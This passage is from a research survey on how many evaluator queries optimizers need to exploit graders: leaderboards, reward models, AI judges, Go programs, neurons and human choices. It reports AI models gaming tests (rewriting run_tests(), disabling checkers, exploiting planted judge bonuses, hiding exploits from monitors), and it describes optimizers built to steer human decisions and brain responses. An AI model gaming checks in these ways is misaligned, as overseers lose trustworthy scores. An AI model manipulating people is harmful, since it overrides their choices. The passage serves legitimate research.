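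Several explanations fit this record. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity of competing models, which leaves less room for lucky differences. It also cites evidence that having many classes helps, presumably because a random guess is then rarely right. The same effect may have protected ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark whose answers are whole grids of coloured cells. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that four contests disclosed about 10,000 scores, or n², on the same 100 hidden tasks. The paper still describes the leakage as a substantial risk, and the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark has separate hidden sets for the live leaderboard and the final ranking.

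Bertran and colleagues propose that successful methods can be described in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test set. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of scores from a validation set. Accuracy on separate held-out data improved along with the validation scores throughout. A new agent that received only a 32-token summary of the method came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Agents that were told only whether each model was a new best did at least as well as those that saw the scores.

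The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The experiment doesn't show how many scores a determined agent would need to overfit without seeing the examples. For a two-label task with 5,000 validation examples, the formula above gives a false gain of 5 points after about 125 random submissions. The good record of ordinary research is therefore weak evidence about an optimizer that is trying to exploit the test set.

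### Choosing among private submissions

Ranking many models also inflates the top score, even if nobody uses the feedback. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They estimate that the top two models' shared score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so many of the apparent gains were no larger than this bias.

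A provider can increase the effect by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models' answers and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. The overlap does show that a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a provider benefits from that noise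 when it can pick the higher score.

This benefit can be estimated from the intervals, which extended about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is just under 11, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues' simulation shows a larger effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its size, reporting about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 for 10 in another. The simulated variants also differ in real skill, so part of the effect comes from picking models that users prefer, which isn't an exploit.

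Access to the evaluator's data may matter more than lucky scores. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. In April 2026, the rules of the site, now called Arena, required a model tested before release to be identical to the public version. This stops a provider from advertising the score of a model it never releases, but doesn't by itself stop it from testing several candidates and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

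Outsiders usually can't see how many variants a provider tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many private attempts it would take for a published lead to lose statistical significance. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the advantage of trying many. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models were not significant even if each provider had made only one attempt.

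## Reward models and AI judges under optimization

A reward model scores each response separately, whereas a test set gives one score for a whole set of predictions. Developers use the reward model's scores to train other models, so one training run can involve tens of thousands of queries.

A reward model is usually a language model modified to produce a single number. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit the reward model so that, for responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

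1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. Training is therefore an adaptive search with score feedback, and every scored response is a query. Other graders can replace the reward model, such as a program that runs tests on code or an AI judge (a language model that marks responses against written criteria).

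### Counting the queries in a training run

The number of queries in a run is

prompts per step × responses per prompt × steps.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. The standard setting was 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or 256 queries per step. At that rate, the runs' 75,399 steps come to 19.3 million queries, an average of 232 steps and about 59,400 queries per run.

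That is six times the Square Attack's budget for one image. Most of the runs used a set of 992 problems, so each problem got only about 60 responses. But a trick that earns a high score on one problem often works on others, and the model carries over what it has learned, so the total for the run is more relevant than the number per problem.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model and involves no training. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the optimizer keeps the one with the highest score. This takes n queries per prompt, and the optimizer learns nothing that helps with the next prompt.

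Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far either method moves the output from the original model. If the original model gives response x with probability p(x) and the optimized one gives it with probability q(x), the divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the optimized model's responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, provided that no two responses tie:

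1. Let u be the share of the original model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response from the original model, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Its density is therefore n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 for the original model.
3. The divergence is the average of log(n × u^(n−1)), or log n + (n − 1) log u.
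4. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3 nats once n is large.

### How true quality rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to measure true quality, because human labels would be very expensive at this scale. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

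The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n;
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method. A larger α makes the early rise steeper, and a larger β makes the decline start sooner. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

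These distances correspond to very different numbers of queries. Suppose the gold score under best-of-n peaks at exactly n = 1,000. The formula then gives the following gains:

| Responses per prompt | KL divergence in nats | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 97% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 78% |

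Best-of-n would need about 50 billion responses per prompt to lose the whole gain, far more than Gao and colleagues tested. Reinforcement learning increases d much faster. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run 2.7 times as long as it should be would therefore lose everything it had gained. A reward model that holds up well under best-of-n may still fail in a moderately long training run.

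Divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because reinforcement learning used far more of it, both to reach the peak gold score and to go past that peak. A safe limit for one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak there.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, where quality and noise are normally distributed with variances V and W. Selection then raises true quality by V/(V + W) times the gain in proxy score, on average. This is half the gain when the variances are equal, and average true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example,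 if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Results for individual prompts also vary a lot around the average curves. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole, which the gold model mistakenly scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

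### Better reward models and more data

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased. The gold score therefore rose the same way early on for every size, but began to decline later with larger reward models.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss (a measure of error) of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Training once on 8,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655, while training four times on 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684.

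The size of the language model being trained had little effect on over-optimization. Gold scores for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Penalizing divergence acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and keeps the divergence to at most K nats. The average gain in true reward is then at most

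σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This combines two limits. The first is that a policy within K nats of one that has no information about quality can gain at most σ√(2K), which matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer has no information about the rest, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

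Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise this limit, however well the developer uses the data. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the largest useful n grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Because the bound levels off rather than falling, it limits the height of the peak but doesn't explain the decline after it.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they took the highest gold score reached with any n up to 8,192. With their smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, against 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is almost linear in log M. √(log M) fitted better in the tests for the two larger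 proxies, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest one when the labels were noisy. Under either formula, a tenfold increase in data raises the highest gold score only modestly.

Some training methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls with these methods too. The reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, both fitted well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact curve.

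### When exploits take over a training run

With programming tasks and AI judges, researchers can often identify individual exploits and see when they become common. They call the use of these exploits reward hacking. In most of Deng and colleagues' runs, the prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but didn't show the function. A model could get full marks for wrong answers by writing its own version that approved them.

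Deng and colleagues define the *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the responses are exploits. The first exploit can come much earlier, after about 1/p queries on average if the original model produces one with probability p per response. Each rewarded exploit then makes similar responses more likely.

EleutherAI, a research group, suggests comparing the probability of an exploit with the total number of responses in the run. With 59,400 responses, an exploit with p = 10^(−8) has a 0.06% chance of appearing at least once. Such small probabilities are hard to estimate because many different texts can be exploits. The probability of an exploit can also rise during training before any exploit has earned a reward.

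The initial probability of an exploit doesn't determine when the onset occurs either. Deng and colleagues found that a model with more exploits at the start could take much longer to reach the onset than one with fewer. The learning rate and the order of the problems both affected the timing. Starting with easy problems tended to make the onset earlier, perhaps because correct solutions became rare later in the run and competed less with exploits.

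With more responses per prompt, the onset also came after fewer steps. But 64 responses per prompt use 1,024 queries per step, four times the standard number, so the onset comes after fewer queries only if it takes less than a quarter as many steps.

To predict the onset without a full run, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct answer, an exploit or another failure on each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each plan. Both errors were exactly zero for one plan, presumably because no run reached the onset, in which case the paper records the run's length as the onset. Without that plan, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator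 also helped them choose four problem orders for which the onset came 96.6% later, on average, than for four standard orders.

### AI judges with planted preferences

An AI judge's errors are harder to identify than a flaw in a test program. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by deliberately introducing a known error. One judge scored each response against the criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular irrelevant feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the combined score and tracked the first judge's score separately.

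They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the bonus had visibly raised the average score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The table gives that step for each combination.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | not reached | 68 |
| A fixed layout | 301 | not reached |
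| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

Wang and colleagues relate when the model began exploiting each feature to how often that feature accompanied good work early in training. For the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of finding the feature in a good response by the odds of finding it in a poor one. The three features that the model exploited by step 116 had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09, while self-praise had 0.53 and 0.57. Features that often occur in good responses become more common as the model improves, so it has more chances to discover the bonus. Six cases are too few to establish this firmly, but the pattern is plausible. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features in the two combinations that never led to exploitation were too rare for the model to discover in time.

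A larger bonus also sped up discovery. For particular words in the health task, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. Once exploitation had begun, the feature spread quickly in every case except the fixed layout. The model may have found the layout difficult to produce, since it did so only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

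The exploits also displaced useful learning. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Exploits learned before the search begins

Prior knowledge can shorten the search considerably. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models two files they could edit, one with an arithmetic puzzle and the other with the code that checks the answer. Only two of eight models learned to exploit this access during reinforcement learning. One of them changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

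Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to exploit the checker on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini. Fewer than 200 of these solutions, about 1.2%, were exploits, which the usual filter for correct solutions had missed because they passed the tests. After this fine-tuning, most of the larger models began exploiting the checker within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one eventually exploited it in 96% of its answers. That model almost always disabled the check, whereas the model that had found an exploit on its own changed the puzzle.

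With 32 puzzles per step, 100 steps cover 3,200 puzzles, each with several responses. In a separate test with smaller models and 2,000 fine-tuning examples, exploitation began earlier when a higher share of the examples were exploits. One of the larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, never learned the exploit even after fine-tuning.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, models learned to exploit their evaluators very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for exploits. Every model whose size is reported in these onset experiments was small by current standards. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models exploit their graders in more sophisticated ways, so counts from small models may not apply to larger ones.

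Developers can add a monitor that looks for exploits and lowers the reward when it finds one. The monitor then becomes a second evaluator that the model is optimized against. Deng and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, warn that the model may learn to hide its exploits from the monitor.

### Adversaries trained against a Go program

Training can also find weaknesses in an evaluator that is much better at the task than its opponent. KataGo is a superhuman program for the board game Go. It chooses its moves by judging positions, so an opponent can search for positions it misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it. The programs did not play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders.

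At that win rate, an opponent needs an average of 1.03 games per win. Nearly all of the search took place during training, and the win rate doesn't include it. Once training had found the method, human experts could also learn it and beat KataGo consistently, without a computer's help or any search of their own.

Training KataGo against the attack closed off the known exploits, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the core weakness remained.

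### Can a grader withstand strong search?

Researchers disagree about whether any grader can be safe to optimize against. The pessimistic argument starts from the optimizer's curse, the same effect that inflates the top score on a leaderboard. The more options someone chooses from, the more the highest rating tends to overstate the winner's quality. There are so many possible long plans and computer programs that some bad ones will almost certainly get top ratings, and a strong enough search will find them.

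A more capable grader may still be exploited if the optimizer becomes more capable too. Checking work is often easier than producing it, but this may not be true when the work is designed to get past a particular checker. This argument is about AI systems that choose whatever plan a grader would rate highest. Training a model on a grader's scores doesn't necessarily turn it into such a system.

The reply is that developers don't have to optimize against a fixed reward model for that long, because they can collect new human judgements of the model's current responses and update the reward model during training. The reward model then has to be accurate only for the kinds of responses the model gives now, until the next update. If an exploit appears, people mark it down and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding it. On this view, an easily exploited reward model makes training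 more expensive, because developers need more human labels, but doesn't make training fail.

The dispute then depends largely on how many labels that takes. The number may stay manageable if one correction also removes similar exploits, but it could become impossibly large if nearly every exploit needs its own correction. Gao and colleagues' curves give the reply some support, because true quality improves early in the optimization. The Go results count against it, since training on known attacks left the weakness in place. The fine-tuning results on the arithmetic puzzle also count against it, since fewer than 200 uncorrected exploits had a large effect later. The reply also depends on people recognizing an exploit when they see one.

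The planted preferences give a rough idea of how often updates would be needed. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. At Deng and colleagues' standard rate of 256 queries per step, that would be about 17,000 to 122,000 queries. A first update at step 500 would have come too late in all six cases. With updates every 50 steps, at least one would have come before exploitation began in each case, but people would have had to notice the exploit while it was still rare.

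## Search guided by recordings from the brain

Nerve cells in the visual system fire more often for some pictures than for others. An electrode beside such a cell can record its firing rate, which an optimizer can treat as a score and use to choose the next pictures. Neuroscientists run these closed-loop searches to find out what a cell responds to.

The experiments measure only how many queries an optimizer needs to push part of a living brain to an extreme response. A picture that makes a cell fire unusually fast isn't an exploit, because a firing rate isn't a judgement and there is no standard for how strongly the cell should respond.

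### How XDream works

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, introduced a system called XDream. They tested it mainly on macaque monkeys with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to complex shapes such as faces. Its image generator is a neural network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels. A picture of that size consists of 196,608 numbers, so searching among codes leaves 48 times fewer numbers to adjust. The search works as follows:

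1. Start with 40 codes that produce grey textures.
2. Show each picture once for 100 milliseconds, followed by a short blank, while the monkey looks at a fixed point. Count how often the cell fires between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, and subtract the background rate.
3. Keep the 10 codes with the highest scores.
4. Make 30 new codes by combining pairs of existing ones, with a preference for high scorers, and change about a quarter of the numbers at random.
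5. Return to step 2 with the new set of 40.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding and mutation. It ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 presentations of synthetic pictures, over one to three hours. Each generation also included 40 presentations of fixed reference pictures, such as faces, bodies and places.

Ponce and colleagues found that firing rates for the synthetic pictures rose significantly in 45 of 46 searches. The strongest response to any synthetic picture was significantly higher than the strongest response to any reference picture in 24 searches and significantly lower in one, with no clear difference in the other 21. The method also worked when the score was the average over a whole array of electrodes.

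### Presentations needed

Ponce and colleagues don't report how many presentations it typically took for synthetic pictures to overtake natural ones. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives a related figure from about 250 searches in two monkeys. These searches used the same type of generator with CMA-ES, an optimizer that adapts the size and direction of its random changes as scores come in. The table gives the results for each monkey. V1 and V2 are the first stages of the visual cortex, and V4 is an intermediate one.

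| Area | Final pictures beat the reference pictures | Generations to half the maximum response |
|---|---|---|
| V1/V2 | 97% and 89% of searches | 10.5 and 12.0 |
| V4 | 79% and 67% | 13.7 and 14.6 |
| Inferior temporal | 61% and 55% | 17.5 and 16.4 |

The search took between 315 and 525 presentations to reach half the maximum response, at about 30 pictures per generation. The reference pictures were hard to beat because Rose and colleagues had selected them for the strong responses they evoked.

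A monkey can't view a million photographs for comparison, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, ran the search on units in artificial networks. For a unit that detects goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs produced an activation of 30.7, and the best of 1.4 million produced 40.6. XDream reached 72.4 with 10,000 presentations, and most of the gain came in the first 6,000. In 26 of the 28 network layers tested, its pictures typically activated units more strongly than the best of the 1.4 million photographs. Feedback may not explain all of this advantage, since the generator can also produce pictures unlike any photograph.

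### Two generators in parallel

The choice of generator can decide whether a search succeeds. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once on the same recording site in a macaque's brain. One used XDream's generator, which tends to produce textures and fragments of shapes. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of whole objects from a code of 256 numbers. Both searches used CMA-ES, and the experimenters mixed the two sets of pictures together so that changes in the monkey's attention would affect both searches equally.

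Each picture appeared once for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond gap. A block contained 25 to 40 pictures from each generator, and sessions lasted 10 to 60 blocks. Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if the firing rate in two consecutive blocks was significantly higher than in the first two. They analysed 154 pairs of searches in two monkeys.

| Area | Texture generator succeeded | Object generator succeeded | Blocks to 80% of the maximum gain, texture generator |
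|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10.1 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 | 14.3 |
| Posterior inferotemporal | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 | 22.1 |

Converted to presentations, the last column is roughly 250 to 400 for V1, 360 to 570 for V4 and 550 to 880 for the posterior inferotemporal cortex. These averages leave out failed searches, which were more than a third of all searches in the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

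In V1, the texture generator succeeded at every site, but an experimenter who had tried only the object generator might have concluded that pictures could not drive these cells any harder. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators ended at almost the same firing rates. When both succeeded there, the object generator was faster, taking 17.7 blocks against 22.3 for the texture generator. The generators differ in design and training as well as in the pictures they produce, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

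The success criterion is fairly lenient, because it compares a search with its own beginning rather than with natural pictures, and because testing the best pair out of dozens of blocks makes a success by chance more likely. But the object generator's ten failures in V1 suggest that false successes were not common.

Wang and Ponce also checked whether their searches had stopped near a peak. In further experiments with the object generator, they varied the final picture in 10 to 20 directions and measured the firing rate. After searches that reached high firing rates, 52% of the directions that affected the cell showed a peak with lower rates on both sides, compared with 25% after weaker searches. Many of the stronger searches had therefore probably reached a local maximum, where presenting more slight variations of the picture would have raised the firing rate little.

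### Noise and fatigue

Unlike a classifier's score, a cell's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next. A common model treats the number of spikes (single firings of the cell) as a Poisson variable, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Suppose one picture produces 20 spikes on average and another produces 22. If each is shown once, the difference between the two counts has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √42, about 6.5, so the counts rank the pictures correctly only about 62% of the time. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take nearly 30 presentations of each.

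XDream instead shows each picture once and uses the remaining presentations for new pictures. Individual scores are unreliable, but codes that produce good pictures still tend to leave more descendants. To test this, Xiao and Kreiman added Poisson noise to their artificial units. Even when a good picture produced only 5 spikes, XDream beat the best of 1.4 million photographs for about half of the units in every tested layer except the deepest.

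Noise also changed which optimizer was best. Without noise, a method that estimates slopes from small differences in score beat the genetic algorithm in three of the five layers tested. With noise, it did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five. A method that needs few queries against a classifier may therefore be a poor choice when the scores come from a brain.

The cells' responses also drift during a session. In Rose and colleagues' searches, median responses to the unchanging reference pictures fell by 2 to 7 spikes per second, depending on the monkey and the area, while responses to the synthetic pictures rose by 16 to 55. Repeating a single picture seems to matter less. Wang and Ponce examined 37 sessions in which one picture appeared more than 50 times, and only three recording channels showed a significant trend, slightly upward in each. The monkey's patience is a firmer limit,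 since Ponce and colleagues' sessions lasted only as long as the animal would keep its eyes on the fixed point.

### Searching on a fitted model

Experimenters can instead record a cell's responses to a large set of pictures, fit a model that predicts the responses, and optimize pictures on the model as a surrogate for the cell. They can choose all the recorded pictures in advance and reuse the same recordings for many later searches.

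Ponce and colleagues compared the two approaches at two recording sites in one monkey. While XDream ran, they recorded responses to natural pictures and fitted a linear model to them, using features from an image-recognition network. They then optimized new pictures on the model and showed these to the monkey alongside XDream's, with 25 to 36 presentations of each. XDream's pictures produced significantly stronger responses.

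The model's errors explain why. It predicted responses to natural pictures reasonably well, but overestimated responses to the pictures optimized on it and underestimated responses to XDream's pictures. Reward models can fail in a similar way under heavy optimization. Two sites and a simple model are not enough to settle which approach is better, and other laboratories have used fitted models successfully in V1 and V4. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the approaches, which would let the optimizer search mostly on a model and check the results on the cell.

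### Brain scans of people

Most research on people uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. Such a slow signal makes a closed loop difficult. A search in the posterior inferotemporal cortex needed 550 to 880 presentations, which take less than four minutes at four pictures per second. At three seconds per picture, a typical pace in a scanner, they would take 28 to 44 minutes, not counting rests or repetitions to reduce noise. Researchers therefore usually optimize on a fitted model instead.

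In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this kind called NeuroGen. They used one model for each of eight people, who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs two or three times over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. They averaged the eight models into a group model and used it to select photographs and generate pictures for three brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and words.

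Six new people then looked at 480 of these pictures. In all three regions, pictures chosen for a maximal response had a significantly greater effect than pictures chosen for an average one. The optimizer achieved this without querying any of the six, using only what it had learned from other people.

Gu and colleagues then used each person's 480 responses to build a personal model, a weighted sum of the eight original models. In a second session of 128 pictures, they compared synthetic pictures made for that person with ones made for the other participants. The personal pictures had an advantage of 0.07 on a normalized scale in the targeted face region, which was not significant, and significant advantages of 0.11 to 0.18 in three other face regions. Photographs chosen for the person had no significant advantage in any face region over those chosen for others. Most of the effect therefore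 seems to come from what people have in common, although a personal model built from more data might do better.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, also found that such pictures work on new people. They optimized pictures for five regions using the average predictions for four people, then showed them to four others. In three of the regions, responses were significantly stronger to pictures made for that region than to pictures made for other regions. Each picture took 2,500 optimization steps, all on the model.

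A newer method, *NeuroVolve*, also targets regions outside the visual cortex. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) targeted the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, using models of the same eight people that Gu and colleagues had used. The optimizer started from photographs with a predicted response near zero and altered them to raise or lower the prediction. A second set of models, which didn't guide the optimization, helped determine when to stop. Six new people each saw 325 pictures twice.

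Pictures designed to raise the amygdala's response produced a higher response than the starting photographs, but those designed to lower it had no significant effect. The reported test statistic implies that the type of picture accounted for about a third of the variation in average response between pictures. The generated pictures did no better than the photographs with the highest predicted responses, found by searching a collection of 72,000.

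The statistical test used the pictures rather than the people as the sample, so it provides little evidence about how consistently other viewers would respond. A stronger amygdala response also does not by itself show that anyone felt or decided anything differently.

### Search with scalp electrodes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast enough for a closed loop, but the signal is noisy and combines the activity of many cells. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for pictures whose EEG response resembles a chosen target response.

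Li and colleagues developed the system largely on models of ten people's EEG, fitted to four recordings per picture. The best type of model had an average correlation of 0.34 with the real signal, not far below the estimated limit of 0.39 set by noise. In simulated searches through 600 pictures, starting from 10 random ones, the responses became more similar to the target over successive rounds. The correlation between similarity in EEG and similarity in picture content was only 0.23, so a close match in the signal is weak evidence of a similar picture. The simulations treated each person separately, so they don't show whether pictures found for one person would work on another. Li and colleagues also tested the system on volunteers, in a matching task guided by their EEG and a separate task guided by their ratings of emotion.

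An optimizer that interacts with people through a screen normally has no electrodes or scanner and can observe only what they say and do. It then can't run a closed loop on their brain responses, but it can still show them pictures optimized on models of other people's brains. In the fMRI experiments, such pictures affected new viewers whose brains had not been recorded beforehand.

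## Human judgement and choice

People answer slowly and get bored, so researchers studying how an optimizer could steer people's choices usually run most of the search on a model of human behaviour, then test the result on new people.

### Steering choices with a model of the learner

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied this approach to three simple computer games. It has four steps:

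1. Record the choices of several hundred people who play the game under normal conditions.
2. Fit a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of events so far, to predict each person's next choice. This is the learner model.
3. Train an optimizer by reinforcement learning to steer the learner model towards a chosen behaviour. The learner model stays fixed in the meantime.
4. Let the trained optimizer play against new people. In two of the games, the learner model follows each person's choices and passes its summary to the optimizer, which decides what happens next.

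In the bandit game, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and finds out each time whether the choice earned a cent. The optimizer tries to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decides which squares would pay, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game.

In the go/no-go game, people press the space bar when they see one shape and do not press it when they see another, which appears on 10% of the 350 trials. The optimizer controls only when the rare shape appears, and its objective is to cause mistakes.

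In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person receives 20 units and gives any share of them to the optimizer. That share triples, and the optimizer returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the optimizer to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' totals equal.

| Game | People behind the learner model | New people tested | Trials each | Result |
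|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 484 | 157 | 100 | 70% of choices went to the target, against 50% with no bias |
| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 350 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | 10 | The optimizer earned significantly more than random repayments did |
| Trust, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | 10 | The gap between the players was significantly smaller than with random repayments |

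In the bandit game, the optimizer placed rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one. In one simulation, the learner model tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. The optimizer put a reward on the other square for that next choice, when it would go uncollected.

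In the trust game, the version that maximized its earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them.

The go/no-go optimizer added only 2.2 errors in 350 trials, but it had no information about the person it was playing, so its effect came entirely from tendencies that people share. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people the sequence affected most.

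### Few real trials, many simulated ones

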